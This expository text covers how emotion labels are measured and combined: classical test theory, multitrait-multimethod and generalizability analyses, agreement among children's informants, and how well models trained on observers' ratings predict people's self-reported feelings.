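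In 1888 Francis Edgeworth proposed that the average opinion of competent critics could count as the true judgment of a student's essay, with each critic's distance from the average as error. Denny Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, follows this idea into classical test theory, the theory of measurement that psychologists know best. Its basic equation is:

observed score = true score + error

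Edgeworth took the idea from astronomy. Astronomers who measure a planet's position many times get slightly different results. If the errors are accidental, they tend to cancel, and the average approaches the planet's actual position. The planet has that position whether or not anyone measures it, and the claim that the errors cancel could turn out to be false.

Nobody can measure a debater's fear repeatedly under the same conditions, because she would remember her earlier answers, get tired or calm down. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 book gave the theory its standard form, therefore used a thought experiment in which a researcher repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, wiping his memory after each answer. The true score is the expected value, or long-run average, of his answers, and the error in any one answer is its difference from that average.

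Under this definition, the errors average zero whatever Mr Brown is like. Borsboom points out that this turns an assumption about the world into a tautology. Suppose the debater's fear is 5 on a five-point scale, but she thinks of herself as calm and would answer 2 on average if she were asked repeatedly, with her memory wiped each time. Her report then has a true score of 2. The panel's ratings might have a true score of 1, and neither score equals the strength of her fear.

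Borsboom argues that some textbooks are mistaken in describing the true score as the construct itself, because a true score is defined by a particular test and cannot be a trait that exists independently of that test. Treating the true score as evidence of a real state requires a further argument.

Combining two sets of ratings also requires an assumption about how the true scores in each set relate. The sets are parallel if each person has the same true score on both and the errors are equally large. They are tau-equivalent if the true scores match but the errors differ in size, and essentially tau-equivalent if the true scores differ by the same amount for everyone, as when one observer always rates half a point higher. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a panel's mean, assumes parallel ratings.

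These assumptions have testable consequences. Parallel ratings must have equal means, equal variances and equal correlations with one another. Self-reports and observers' ratings often fail the last requirement. In the helpdesk study, for example, the annotators agreed much better with one another than with the customers. According to Borsboom, psychologists who apply classical test theory typically don't run such tests. His *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006) lists the theory's dominance among the reasons psychologists have been slow to adopt newer psychometric models.

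Two measures could pass the tests and still measure different things. Borsboom imagines a population in which height and weight correlate perfectly and happen to have the same numerical values. A researcher could use a tape measure to estimate the reliability of the weighing scales and get the right answer, but only by luck.

### A shared cause or a defined score

In a reflective model, one hidden state causes all the reports. A person's fear makes her report fear and also makes her voice shake, which leads observers to report it. If every variable has a variance of 1, each report is:

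report = λ × hidden state + error

Here λ (lambda) is the correlation between a report and the hidden state. If the reports' errors are unrelated, two reports correlate only because the hidden state affects both, and their correlation is the product of their lambdas. All accurate reports should therefore correlate positively with one another.

The model also makes a more precise prediction. Let r_ss be the correlation between two self-reports of the same moment, r_oo the correlation between two observers, and r_so the correlation between a self-report and an observer. Two self-reports have the same lambda, so r_ss is its square, and the same goes for r_oo and the observers' lambda. It follows that:

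r_so = √(r_ss × r_oo)

The earlier panel example used invented correlations of 0.40 between observers and 0.30 between an observer and the self-report. If two self-reports correlated at 0.70 and all the reports had a single cause, the correlation between self-report and observer would be 0.53, well above 0.30. Two different but related states, correlated at 0.57 (0.30/0.53), would fit better. If the person repeated her first answers from memory, that would inflate the correlation between her self-reports and might explain some of the gap between 0.30 and 0.53.

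Most emotion datasets have only one self-report per moment, so researchers can't run this test. A reflective model will fit the other two correlations anyway, by treating the self-report as very unreliable. In the example, the model's hidden state would correlate at 0.63 with each observer but at only 0.47 with the self-report. Its "true emotion" would then mainly be the opinion the observers share.

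Suppose one state causes all the reports, and a person judges her own feelings better than a stranger does. Her lambda might be 0.9 and each observer's 0.5. Observers would then correlate at 0.45 with her and at 0.25 with one another. Most of the studies that compared the two kinds of agreement found instead that observers agreed more with one another than with the person. Under a single-cause model, those results mean that people are worse than strangers at reporting their own emotions. More plausibly, the observers share errors, or their ratings measure something other than the feeling. Busso and Narayanan's actors come closest to fitting the model, at least for valence.

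If a reflective model is correct and all the reports are equally accurate, the best way to combine them is a plain average. If the model is correct but the reports differ in accuracy, each report's weight should be proportional to its lambda divided by its error variance. For example, a self-report with a lambda of 0.9 should get about seven times the weight of an observer rating with a lambda of 0.5.

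A formative model reverses the relation. The parts do not share a cause, and the score is whatever the researcher defines it to be. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which a researcher may calculate from income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status, but the status is not assumed to have caused the pay rise. An airline could similarly define a "bad call" score that gives equal weight to a customer's reported feelings and the call-centre staff's impression of the customer.

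The parts of a formative score can have any correlation, even a negative one, so whether the customer and the staff agree would not count for or against the airline's score. Low correlations can even help with prediction, according to slides from the Personality Project, a website about personality research. Suppose two reports each correlate at 0.30 with whether the customer leaves the airline. Their sum correlates with leaving at 0.32 if the reports correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.42 if they are uncorrelated.

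A researcher can therefore always average reports in a formative model, but has to justify the weights by the purpose of the score. In a plain average, each extra observer reduces the weight of the self-report. To keep its definition fixed, the airline would have to average the staff's ratings first and then combine that average with the customer's rating. The combined score could be useful, but it would not be a more accurate measure of what the customer felt.

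The term "ground truth" implies a reflective model. According to Borsboom, a theorist who equates a psychological concept with the hidden variable in that model must also accept that the variable really exists. Someone who averages ratings for convenience and then calls the average the rated person's true emotion is interpreting a formative score as a reflective one.

### Testing valence and arousal together

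A positive correlation between self-reports and panel ratings is weak evidence that they measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a stricter test, which requires at least two attributes, each measured by at least two methods. In the invented table below, the attributes are valence and arousal, and the methods are self-report and the panel's mean rating.

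| | Self, valence | Self, arousal | Panel, valence | Panel, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, valence | (0.80) | | | |
| Self, arousal | 0.45 | (0.75) | | |
| Panel, valence | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Panel, arousal | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which should be the highest values in the table, according to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The correlations between the two sources for the same attribute, 0.40 for valence and 0.15 for arousal, should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between different attributes, whether the ratings come from different sources or the same one.

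Valence passes part of the test. Its correlation of 0.40 between the two sources is higher than the correlation between self-reported arousal and the panel's valence (0.20) and the one between self-reported valence and the panel's arousal (0.15). But it is lower than the correlations between valence and arousal within each source (0.45 and 0.50). Observers may be giving high ratings on both scales to anyone who smiles, or the pleasant moments in these recordings may actually have been more exciting.

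The panel's arousal ratings correlate no better with how aroused people felt than with how pleasant they felt, so researchers have no grounds for combining them with self-reported arousal, though they could make a case for combining the two valence ratings into a rough overall score.

AMIGOS, a study of film viewers, reports correlations between viewers' and annotators' ratings of the same attribute. These correlations alone cannot show whether the annotators distinguished the viewers' valence from their arousal.

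Later researchers turned Campbell and Fiske's comparisons into statistical models and found that the right model depends on the kind of raters. *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data* (Eid and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes interchangeable methods from structurally different ones. Five observers from the same pool are interchangeable because another observer from the pool could replace any of them, but the person in the recording is structurally different because only she can report on her own emotions from the inside. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) notes that in many analyses at least one method factor has estimates that aren't significantly different from zero, and examines what happens when the model doesn't match the kind of raters.

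*A CTC(M−1) Model for Different Types of Raters* describes a model for a mixture of the two kinds that separates individual raters' biases from those they share. The researcher chooses one source as the reference. If that is the self-report, the model divides each observer's ratings into a part that the self-report predicts, a part that only the observers share, and a part specific to that observer.

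In the invented example, the self-report has a reliability of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.30 with one observer's ratings, so its stable part accounts for 0.30²/0.70, or about 13%, of the variance in those ratings. Observers share 40% of their variance with one another, so another 27% is common to them but unrelated to the self-report. The remaining 60%, which includes random error, is specific to the individual observer and is the only part that shrinks as the panel grows.

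The 27% that only the observers share is a bias only if the self-report is the right reference. It could equally be accurate information about how the person came across. Reisenzein, Junge and colleagues (2014), in *Observational Approaches to the Measurement of Emotions*, write that no entirely uncontested gold standard exists for emotion, but that researchers use self-report most often as the criterion because only the person has direct access to the experience and no other measure distinguishes so finely between emotions. Both reasons support using self-report as the reference for felt emotion, but not for how the person came across.

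### The same rating can be signal or error

Classical test theory puts everything that isn't the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, splits that term into separate sources of error. Suppose the same observers rate the valence of every viewer's face at the same ten moments of a film. The ratings could vary for seven reasons, shown here with invented shares of the total variance.

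| Source of variation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.20 | One viewer looks happier than the others throughout |
| Moment | 0.15 | Most viewers look happier during a joke |
| Rater | 0.15 | One observer gives everyone high ratings |
| Person × moment | 0.20 | One viewer looks offended by the joke |
| Person × rater | 0.10 | One observer finds one viewer's face unusually cheerful |
| Moment × rater | 0.05 | One observer rates everyone higher near the end |
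| Remainder | 0.15 | Slips of the hand and everything else |

Which of these count as error depends on what the researcher will do with the ratings. To find out which viewers enjoyed the whole film most, the researcher needs the differences between people. One viewer's reaction to one joke is then a distraction, and averaging over more moments reduces it. With five raters and ten moments, the reliability is:

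0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20/10 + 0.10/5 + 0.15/50) = 0.82

Like a consistency ICC, this formula leaves out a rater's general tendency to give high numbers, which cannot change the viewers' order.

A researcher who wants to follow one viewer's changes during the film needs the reaction that was treated as error before. If a program should offer help when someone's valence drops below 2, the level of the ratings must also be accurate, so a generous rater becomes a problem.

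| Intended use | Signal | Error | One rater | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare viewers' averages over ten moments | Person | Person × moment, person × rater, remainder | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Follow changes in one viewer | Moment, person × moment | Moment × rater, remainder | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Check a viewer's level against a fixed number | Person, moment, person × moment | Rater, person × rater, moment × rater, remainder | 0.55 | 0.86 |

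These reliabilities all come from the same dataset. A researcher who reports only 0.90 has shown that the panel can track changes, but has not shown that its ratings are good enough to trigger an alarm.

Self-reports don't fit neatly into this design. Each person rates only herself, so the analysis cannot separate how she felt from how she uses the scale.

The self-report is also not a random draw from the pool of observers, so a researcher has to add the source of the rating, self or panel, as a fixed category. The disagreement between the debater's report of terror and the panel's rating of "calm" then appears as an interaction between person, moment and source. This interaction counts as error if the researcher wants a score that holds for both sources. But if the researcher wants to measure what the debater felt, averaging the two sources removes part of the signal.

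### Children, parents and teachers

Clinical psychologists call the people who report on a child "informants". In 2015, Andres De Los Reyes and other researchers published a meta-analysis of 341 studies on how well informants agree about the mental health of children and adolescents. The average correlation was 0.28. According to the summary in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*, the average was 0.30 for outward problems such as aggression and 0.25 for inward ones such as anxiety, and informants agreed better if they saw the child in the same setting, as two parents do.

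The figure has changed little in decades. *Whose School Is Safe?* (2026) reports that in 1987 Thomas Achenbach and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.28 between different types of informant, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.60 between informants of the same type. For adults, ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* gives a mean correlation of 0.304 between self-reports and other people's reports collected with different questionnaires.

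Some of the disagreement is systematic, since random error would not push the answers in one direction. *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales* (2026) compared 5,224 German adolescents with their parents. The adolescents generally reported more difficulties than their parents, and the two groups agreed better about behaviour that a parent can see. *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms* (2026) likewise found that young people in a US study consistently reported more inward symptoms than their caregivers.

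### Use more judges?

Brent Roberts and Avshalom Caspi (2001) saw low agreement between judges as an ordinary problem of reliability. They argued that two judges are like a questionnaire with two items, and that the simple remedy is to "use more judges." De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues quote this advice to dispute it in *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (2013).

Roberts and Caspi are right about reliability, since a composite of ten informants' reports that correlate at 0.28 with one another would have a reliability of about 0.80. But a child doesn't have ten different kinds of informant. A clinic can ask a second and third teacher, who will mostly repeat what the first teacher saw, and only the child can give a self-report.

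De Los Reyes and colleagues complain that psychologists justify asking several informants by saying each has a different perspective, but then treat the differences as error. Some do this by averaging the reports. Others use an "and" rule, which counts a problem only if at least two informants report it, or an "or" rule, which needs only one. Only the debater reports terror, so the "and" rule would record no fear and the "or" rule would record fear from the same reports.

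An alternative is to ask why informants disagree. In "converging operations", the reports lead to the same conclusion. In "diverging operations", they differ because the behaviour itself differs, for example between home and school. In "compensating operations", they differ because of a flaw in the measurement, such as one informant's bias or a worse questionnaire. Averaging suits this last case if the flaws tend to cancel out.

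The best evidence that disagreement between reports is meaningful comes from observing children directly. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that when a parent reports disruptive behaviour and the teacher does not, the child is likely to be disruptive with the parent but not with other adults. Averaging the two reports would instead describe the child as mildly disruptive everywhere.

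### Choosing informants who differ

Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed in 2003 that researchers choose informants so that their disagreements can be interpreted. They compared informants to navigation satellites, which can locate a target only if they are in different places. In their model, a report reflects the child's general trait, the setting in which the informant sees the child, the informant's perspective (self or other), and error.

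Three well-chosen informants are enough to cover two settings and two perspectives. A parent and a teacher each observe the child from outside in a different setting, and the child has an inside view of both settings. A mother, a father and a teacher would not work, because none of them can supply the child's perspective.

Kraemer and colleagues then apply principal component analysis, which replaces the three reports with three uncorrelated weighted sums. The first sum should give every informant a positive weight and represent the trait. Of the other two, one should contrast the two settings, and the other should contrast the self-report with the other informants' reports.

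The expected pattern of signs is weak evidence for this interpretation, because when three reports all correlate positively, the first component always has weights of the same sign and the other two have mixed signs. Researchers therefore need to check the components against something outside the reports.

Charamut and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first such test, using six surveys of social anxiety and related problems with 134 adolescents. Each adolescent spent about 20 minutes with research staff who posed as unfamiliar people of the same age. The adolescents, their parents and untrained strangers all filled in the surveys, the strangers after watching recordings of these meetings. The researchers then compared the components with three other measures.

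| Outside measure | Trait | Setting | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety, as rated by trained observers | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Conflict at home, as rated by parents | 0.13 | −0.27 | 0.25 |
| Arousal at rest, as rated by adolescents | 0.38 | 0.02 | −0.27 |

A positive setting score means that the stranger reported more problems than the parent did, and a positive perspective score means that the other informants reported more problems than the adolescent did. So parents reported more conflict when they had also reported more problems than the stranger, and adolescents reported more arousal when they had reported more problems than the other informants. Averaging the reports would have removed these differences between informants.

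*Whose School Is Safe?* predicts from this line of research that each informant should be most accurate about the setting they observe, and these results fit that prediction. But in every case, the outside measure came from one of the informants or from people who had watched the same meetings as the strangers. A parent who tends to notice problems may report more anxiety and more conflict, even if neither is greater. This is the shared-method effect that Campbell and Fiske's test is meant to detect. The study shows that the disagreements are systematic, but not that they are accurate.

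It also offers some support for averaging reports. The trait score alone explained 26% of the variation in observed social anxiety, and the setting score added 6%. On one of the anxiety surveys, the three informants' weights in the trait score were so similar that the score would correlate above 0.99 with a plain average of their standardised reports. On the survey about fear of negative evaluation, however, the stranger's loading was only 0.17, compared with 0.83 for the adolescent and 0.77 for the parent, so the "trait" there is largely what the two family members agree on.

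In an earlier test with 127 adolescents, *Integrating Multiple Informants' Reports* found that the trait score predicted observed social anxiety better than single informants' reports or a composite did. Because the trait score can be close to an average, the size of that advantage probably depends on how researchers construct the composite.

### What a composite can represent

Another argument for composites comes from *Incremental Validity and Informant Effect from a Multi-Method Perspective*, which states that the combined judgment of people who know a person well is a more reliable source on that person's psychological characteristics than the person or any other single informant. This is plausible for a lasting characteristic such as shyness, which friends and teachers see on many occasions, but much less plausible for a passing moment of fear. The argument also assumes that the raters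 know the person, and the outside raters of a debate don't know the debater.

Statisticians who defend the simple sum score point out that, in many common models with one hidden variable, people with higher totals tend to be higher on that variable. In *Practical implications of sum scores being psychometrics' greatest accomplishment*, McNeish (2024) replies that ranking people correctly is not always enough to describe differences between groups or changes over time, and that researchers may struggle to show that a sum represents a single construct. The defence assumes one hidden variable, which is the most doubtful assumption when a self-report and a panel disagree.

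The clinical findings don't transfer to emotion datasets unchanged. A parent and a teacher can both be right because they see the child at different times and in different settings, whereas K-EmoCon's raters all judged the same five-second intervals. Their disagreements can come from differences in perspective and evidence, but not in setting.

Kraemer's advice on choosing informants still applies. Five outside raters who watch the same footage share a perspective and the same evidence, so they would be less informative than a set made up of the debater, the partner who heard the argument, and a stranger who saw only silent footage of the debater's face. The debater and partner would have different perspectives but both know what provoked the reaction, while the partner and stranger would both judge from outside using different evidence.

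A researcher would still have to decide which component to use as the label. Kraemer and colleagues wanted a gold standard for a trait, so they designed the first component to keep what all informants report and exclude differences in perspective. If the debater hides her terror well, it will appear mainly in the contrast between her report and everyone else's. For a label of felt emotion, that contrast is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

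## Can a model trained on observers' labels tell what a person says they felt?

Most large emotion datasets contain only observers' labels, so a company that wants to know how its callers feel will usually have to train its model on strangers' judgments of how other people sounded. Researchers can test whether such a model also predicts felt emotion by using recordings whose speakers rated themselves. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) did this for speech in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, training models on one dataset and testing them on two others.

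### Two datasets with self-reports

One test set was IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations. The other was *MuSE* (Jaiswal, Bara and colleagues, 2020), which contains recordings of 28 University of Michigan students during final exams and again afterwards. The students spoke for at least two minutes on questions such as what they felt most grateful for or what they would save from a burning house. After each answer, they rated their own valence and arousal from 1 to 9. Crowdworkers later rated the answers in clips of about 12 seconds.

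El-Tawil and colleagues first measured how well the observers' labels matched the self-reports. In IEMOCAP, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.561 for arousal and 0.781 for valence. In MuSE, they compared each clip's label with the speaker's rating of the whole answer, and the CCC was −0.039 for arousal and 0.299 for valence. When they averaged the observers' labels over each answer, the CCC rose to 0.350 for valence but fell to −0.179 for arousal.

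The Pearson correlation is always at least as far from zero as the CCC, so the last figure means that students tended to sound calmer to the crowdworkers in the answers after which they reported more excitement. This may be because the figure pools 28 people. Naturally loud students may rate themselves as calm and quiet ones as excited, even if observers correctly notice when each becomes livelier than usual. Researchers could test this by subtracting each student's average from both sets of ratings before comparing them.

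El-Tawil and colleagues think agreement was probably higher in IEMOCAP because the actors rated themselves later, while watching their recordings, whereas the students rated themselves straight after speaking. But agreement could also have been higher because the actors were performing, because they rated a few seconds at a time, or because their observers could see them.

### From matching observers to matching speakers

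El-Tawil and colleagues trained three models on observers' labels from MSP-Podcast, which contains 237 hours of podcast speech. WavLM uses audio, while Longformer and ModernBERT use transcripts. For each dataset and scale, the table shows the CCCs of the model that matched the observers best. The models predicted MuSE's self-reports from each whole answer.

| Dataset and scale | Observers with self-reports | Best model | Model with observers | Model with self-reports |
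|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.04 | WavLM | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | ModernBERT | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | WavLM | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | WavLM | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The MuSE results show that a model's score against observers' ratings can be misleading. WavLM predicted fairly well how excited the students sounded, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how excited they said they were. Predictions of valence matched the self-reports more closely. Longformer scored 0.32, and gpt-oss-20B, a general language model that El-Tawil and colleagues used without further training, scored 0.34.

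For MuSE, the models matched the self-reports about as well as the observers did. A model that reproduced the observers' labels more exactly would probably not match the self-reports much better, because it would also reproduce the errors the observers share.

For valence in IEMOCAP, however, the observers' CCC with the actors was 0.78 and the best model's was only 0.42, so the recordings must have contained evidence that the model missed or never received. The observers could watch the actors and follow the conversation, while the models got one short turn at a time, as either sound or text.

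The paper gives WavLM's arousal score on MuSE as 0.029 ± 0.008, but that margin covers only differences between five training runs, not how much the score would change with a different group of 28 students.

### When the subject matters to the speaker

The models predicted self-reported valence much better when the subject seemed to matter personally to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had expected this based on appraisal theory, reasoning that people may show their feelings more openly when talking about something important to them.

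The model gpt-oss-20B scored each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance, based on factors such as whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. On MuSE, the same model's valence predictions had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) with the self-reports of 0.8 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but the CCC was close to zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, the CCC was 0.7 and 0.65 at the top two levels and about 0.25 at the lowest two.

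The significance scores are the weak point, because no speaker said how much the subject mattered. El-Tawil and colleagues checked a random tenth of the scores for obvious errors, and they want experts to annotate significance in future. Because gpt-oss-20B produced both the significance scores and the best valence predictions, a high score may only mean that the transcript is easy for the model to interpret. For example, someone who says that losing her father was the worst time of her life has chosen a significant subject, but she has also stated her valence directly.

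The significance scores may also reflect how strong the feelings were. El-Tawil and colleagues argue that they don't, because significance hardly correlated with valence (0.01 in MuSE and −0.14 in IEMOCAP). But if people's best and worst experiences both score 5 and their neutral ones score 1, the correlation will be zero even though significance tracks intensity perfectly.

The CCC is higher when ratings are more spread out. Suppose a model's predictions equal the self-report plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the self-reports have a standard deviation of 0.5, the CCC is 0.33. If they have a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.89, although the model's errors are just as large. Reporting the average error at each level would help to separate the effect of spread from the effect of model error.

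The scores could still be useful without measuring significance. A program could use them to decide when not to guess someone's feelings, as long as they also identified the reliable predictions for new speakers. MuSE gives limited evidence of that because it has only 273 answers, an average of about 55 per level.

### Training on self-reports instead

If observers' labels were the only problem, a model trained on self-reports should predict self-reports well. Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2009) ran an early test of this in *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*. They trained separate models on self-reports and observers' ratings for 2,400 short stretches of speech. The speech came from recordings of gamers whose own ratings Truong and her co-authors had compared with observers' ratings in 2008.

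The predictions of the models trained on observers' ratings correlated with those ratings at 0.55 for arousal and 0.41 for valence. The predictions of the models trained on self-reports correlated with the self-reports at only 0.25 for arousal and 0.18 for valence. For valence, always guessing "neutral" would have given the same average error as the model trained on self-reports.

The comparison favoured the observers' labels, as Truong and colleagues partly acknowledge. Each of these labels averaged three people's ratings, and the same small group of observers rated both the training and the test recordings. Each gamer rated only their own speech, so the model was always tested on someone whose ratings were not in its training data. *Speech-based recognition of self-reported and observed emotion in a dimensional space*, a 2012 paper on the same recordings, also found self-reports much harder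 to predict. It found that averaging several observers' ratings improved performance, so averaging probably explains part of the gap.

El-Tawil and colleagues also trained the podcast models further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-reports and tested them again on MuSE. The text models' arousal scores rose from 0.08 to 0.13 and from 0.05 to 0.12, which is still very low, and WavLM's valence score fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The researchers suspect that what WavLM learned from actors did not apply to students speaking naturally. In these experiments, the models learned from one kind of label at a time, but a model can also learn from both jointly.

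Information about the person may help too. In *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection*, Seikavandi, Fimland and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 73 people watching clips of actors. Their models predicted whether viewers' ratings of the actor's emotion and of their own would be low, medium or high. The best F1 scores were 0.77 for the actor's emotion and 0.58 for the viewer's. Adding viewers' personality scores helped most with predicting their own emotion.

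These two F1 scores describe different people's emotions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how self-reports differ from observer ratings. The models' input also included the emotion the actor was portraying, a strong clue to how viewers would rate the actor. And because the same viewers could appear in both the training and test data, a model could have used personality scores to identify a viewer who usually gives high ratings, without learning anything about how personality affects feelings. Seikavandi and colleagues added small random changes to the personality scores to reduce this risk, but testing the model on new people would be more convincing.

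### Bored students and watchful observers

Self-reports are not always harder to predict. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024) studied 124 middle-school students playing *Crystal Island*, a game about investigating a disease outbreak. A character in the game sent text messages asking students how they felt, mostly at certain milestones. Meanwhile, two certified observers in the classroom coded one student at a time.

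The students reported boredom 31.7% of the time and focus 28.9%, while the observers recorded boredom in only 4.7% of observations and concentration in 82.2%. Some bored students may have looked like they were concentrating. But the milestones may also have come at unusually dull moments, so the percentages do not directly measure how often an observer would disagree with a student.

Zambrano and colleagues then trained one set of detectors on the self-reports and another on the observations. Both sets used game logs, which record actions such as reading an article or testing an object for bacteria, and a short survey of the students' tastes in games. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random moment with the emotion higher than a random moment without it, so 0.5 is chance.

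For the five emotions that both methods covered, models predicted self-reports with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.76 and observers' labels with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. The observers' labels were clearly easier to predict for boredom (0.80 against 0.67), but the two sets were about equally easy to predict for focus, confusion and happiness. The self-reports therefore contained a pattern that a model could learn, even from data without faces or voices.

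The two sets of detectors were still poor substitutes for each other. When Zambrano and colleagues ran both on the same 15,964 clips, the correlation between detectors for the same emotion ranged from 0.01 for confusion to 0.24 for happiness. The self-report detector for boredom correlated more strongly with the observers' detector for confusion (0.17) than with their detector for boredom (0.09).

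Weak detectors can disagree even if their labels describe the same state. If two detectors each correlate at 0.4 with a student's boredom and their errors are independent, they correlate at 0.16 with each other. Comparing a student's report with an observer's code for the same moment would test more directly whether the labels describe the same state, but the study collected reports and codes at different times.

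Zambrano and colleagues also compared the detectors' predictions with measures of interest and learning. Students predicted to be more bored tended to be less interested in the game, whether the detector was trained on observers' labels or self-reports. Predicted boredom correlated significantly with learning gains for detectors trained on observers' labels (−0.39), but not for those trained on self-reports (−0.23). That analysis included only 46 students, so the difference is too uncertain to show that predictions based on observers' labels are more closely related to learning gains. Zambrano and colleagues suggest using both sets of detectors.

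### A robot that describes its user

In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) asked whether a vision-language model, which can describe a video in words, could recognise people's emotions as they worked with a robot. In their first study, crowdworkers described the emotions of people in 36 videos of a robot handing over materials for a wooden bird feeder, and Gemini 2.5 Flash described the same videos. Hong and colleagues converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were, using cosine similarity. The average similarity between Gemini's descriptions and the crowdworkers' was 0.860.

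The second study had 40 new participants, who packed bags of sweets with a different robot. To provoke a reaction, the robot sometimes stopped too far away. After each delivery, participants wrote down what they were feeling. The similarity between their reports and Gemini's descriptions averaged 0.693.

Hong and colleagues think the drop probably shows that Gemini is better at describing how people look than how they feel. That fits the speech results and those of Li and colleagues, whose language models missed many of the emotions that authors said their posts expressed. But the two figures come from different people, tasks and robots. The descriptions also differed in style, since observers and Gemini were both told to describe what "the human" was expressing, while participants wrote about themselves. Having observers describe the videos from the second study would allow a fair comparison.

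Neither figure is a percentage of correct answers. In the first study, a version of Gemini's answer that listed only people and objects, with no emotion, still had a similarity of 0.789 to the observers' descriptions, so much of the 0.860 may come from mentioning the same scene. When Hong and colleagues compared only the emotion words, Gemini scored 0.808 and an older face-reading program scored 0.799, a difference that was not statistically significant.

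In the second study, the robot also used Gemini's description to adapt its apology for the failed delivery. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology to a fixed one, but Gemini's descriptions were only slightly more accurate for these 31 than for the other nine (0.697 against 0.678, again not significant). People can like a robot that responds to their emotions even if it hasn't recognised those emotions well.

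### Missing information, noise or timing?

A low score against self-reports could mean that the recordings lack evidence of the feeling, that the self-reports are noisy, or that the labels cover different stretches of time.

Timing is easiest to examine in MuSE, where one self-report covers about ten clips. Suppose half of the variation in a student's valence occurs within answers and half between them, and the student reports the exact average for each answer. Someone who judged every clip perfectly would have a CCC of only 0.67 with the self-reports, but averaging their judgements over each answer would raise it to 1. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged ModernBERT's predictions this way, its CCC rose from 0.20 to 0.28 for valence, but only from 0.04 to 0.08 for arousal. The timing mismatch explains part of the low valence score and very little of the low arousal score. But averaging would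 not help if students reported how they felt when they stopped speaking.

Noise is harder to rule out because none of these studies had people rate their own emotion twice for the same moment. In the gaming study, noise alone could explain the gap if the self-reports were about a fifth as reliable as the observers' average. This figure is the square of the ratio of the correlations (0.25/0.55 for arousal and 0.18/0.41 for valence) and assumes that both models learned equally well. But noisy labels make training harder, so noise could explain the gap even if the self-reports were somewhat more reliable than that.

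The MuSE students' valence ratings had some relation to what observers heard, so the students can't have chosen their ratings at random. If the CCC of 0.8 for the most significant answers holds up, those valence ratings must have a reliability of at least 0.64. The students' arousal ratings could still be much noisier, perhaps because people find it harder to say how excited they were than how pleasant they felt.

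Researchers can test whether observers are missing information by giving them more context. In *MuSE-ing on the impact of utterance ordering on crowdsourced emotion annotations* (2019), eight crowdworkers rated each MuSE clip after hearing clips from many speakers in random order, and another eight rated it while hearing the clips of each answer in sequence. Hearing the clips in sequence brought the ratings only slightly closer to the self-reports. In recordings made after exams, the average distance fell from 1.82 to 1.67 points for arousal and from 1.20 to 1.12 for valence. It fell even less in recordings made during exams.

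Part of this improvement may come from a general shift in the ratings. In the recordings made after exams, hearing the clips in sequence raised the average arousal rating by 0.18 points, which would bring it closer to the self-reports if students generally rated themselves as more excited than they sounded. Observers also agreed slightly less when they heard the clips in sequence, so choosing the method with the highest agreement would have produced labels further from the speakers' self-reports.

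The experiment shows that a lack of context explains little of the gap in MuSE, but it can't show whether the rest of the evidence of what students felt was in their faces, which the crowdworkers did not see, or nowhere in their behaviour. To find out, researchers could have students rate short stretches of their own answers twice, some weeks apart, and have observers rate the same stretches with sound and video. If the students' two arousal ratings agreed closely but were unrelated to the observers' ratings, noise and timing would be poor explanations for the gap, and a better model of the same recordings would be unlikely to help.

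## What can be used in place of one averaged label?

Even a perfect model of the MuSE recordings might fail to recover what the students felt. Researchers can investigate this only because the dataset keeps the students' self-reports separate from the crowdworkers' ratings instead of averaging the two.

Dataset makers can preserve the information that averaging discards. They can keep the self-report and the panel's ratings as separate targets, or keep the whole distribution of the panel's answers. They can record who gave each answer, so that a model can learn how each rater labels emotion. Or they can publish a single label with its spread and the rule that produced it.

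### Separate targets for the person and the panel

Researchers can keep the two kinds of rating as separate targets and predict both what the person would report and what observers would perceive. If the person rated a moment 1 and five observers rated it 4.2 on average, the targets would be 1 and 4.2 instead of 3.67, the average of all six ratings. Researchers can train a separate model for each target, or train one model on both so that it learns features of the voice and face that are useful for each.

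A model can be trained jointly on self-reports and observer ratings, with each kept as a separate label. Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost describe their work in *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion* (2016) as the first attempt at this. They used 967 speaking turns by the six IEMOCAP actors who had labelled their own emotions. For each of five emotions, the model predicted whether the actor had chosen it and whether at least two of the three outside raters had.

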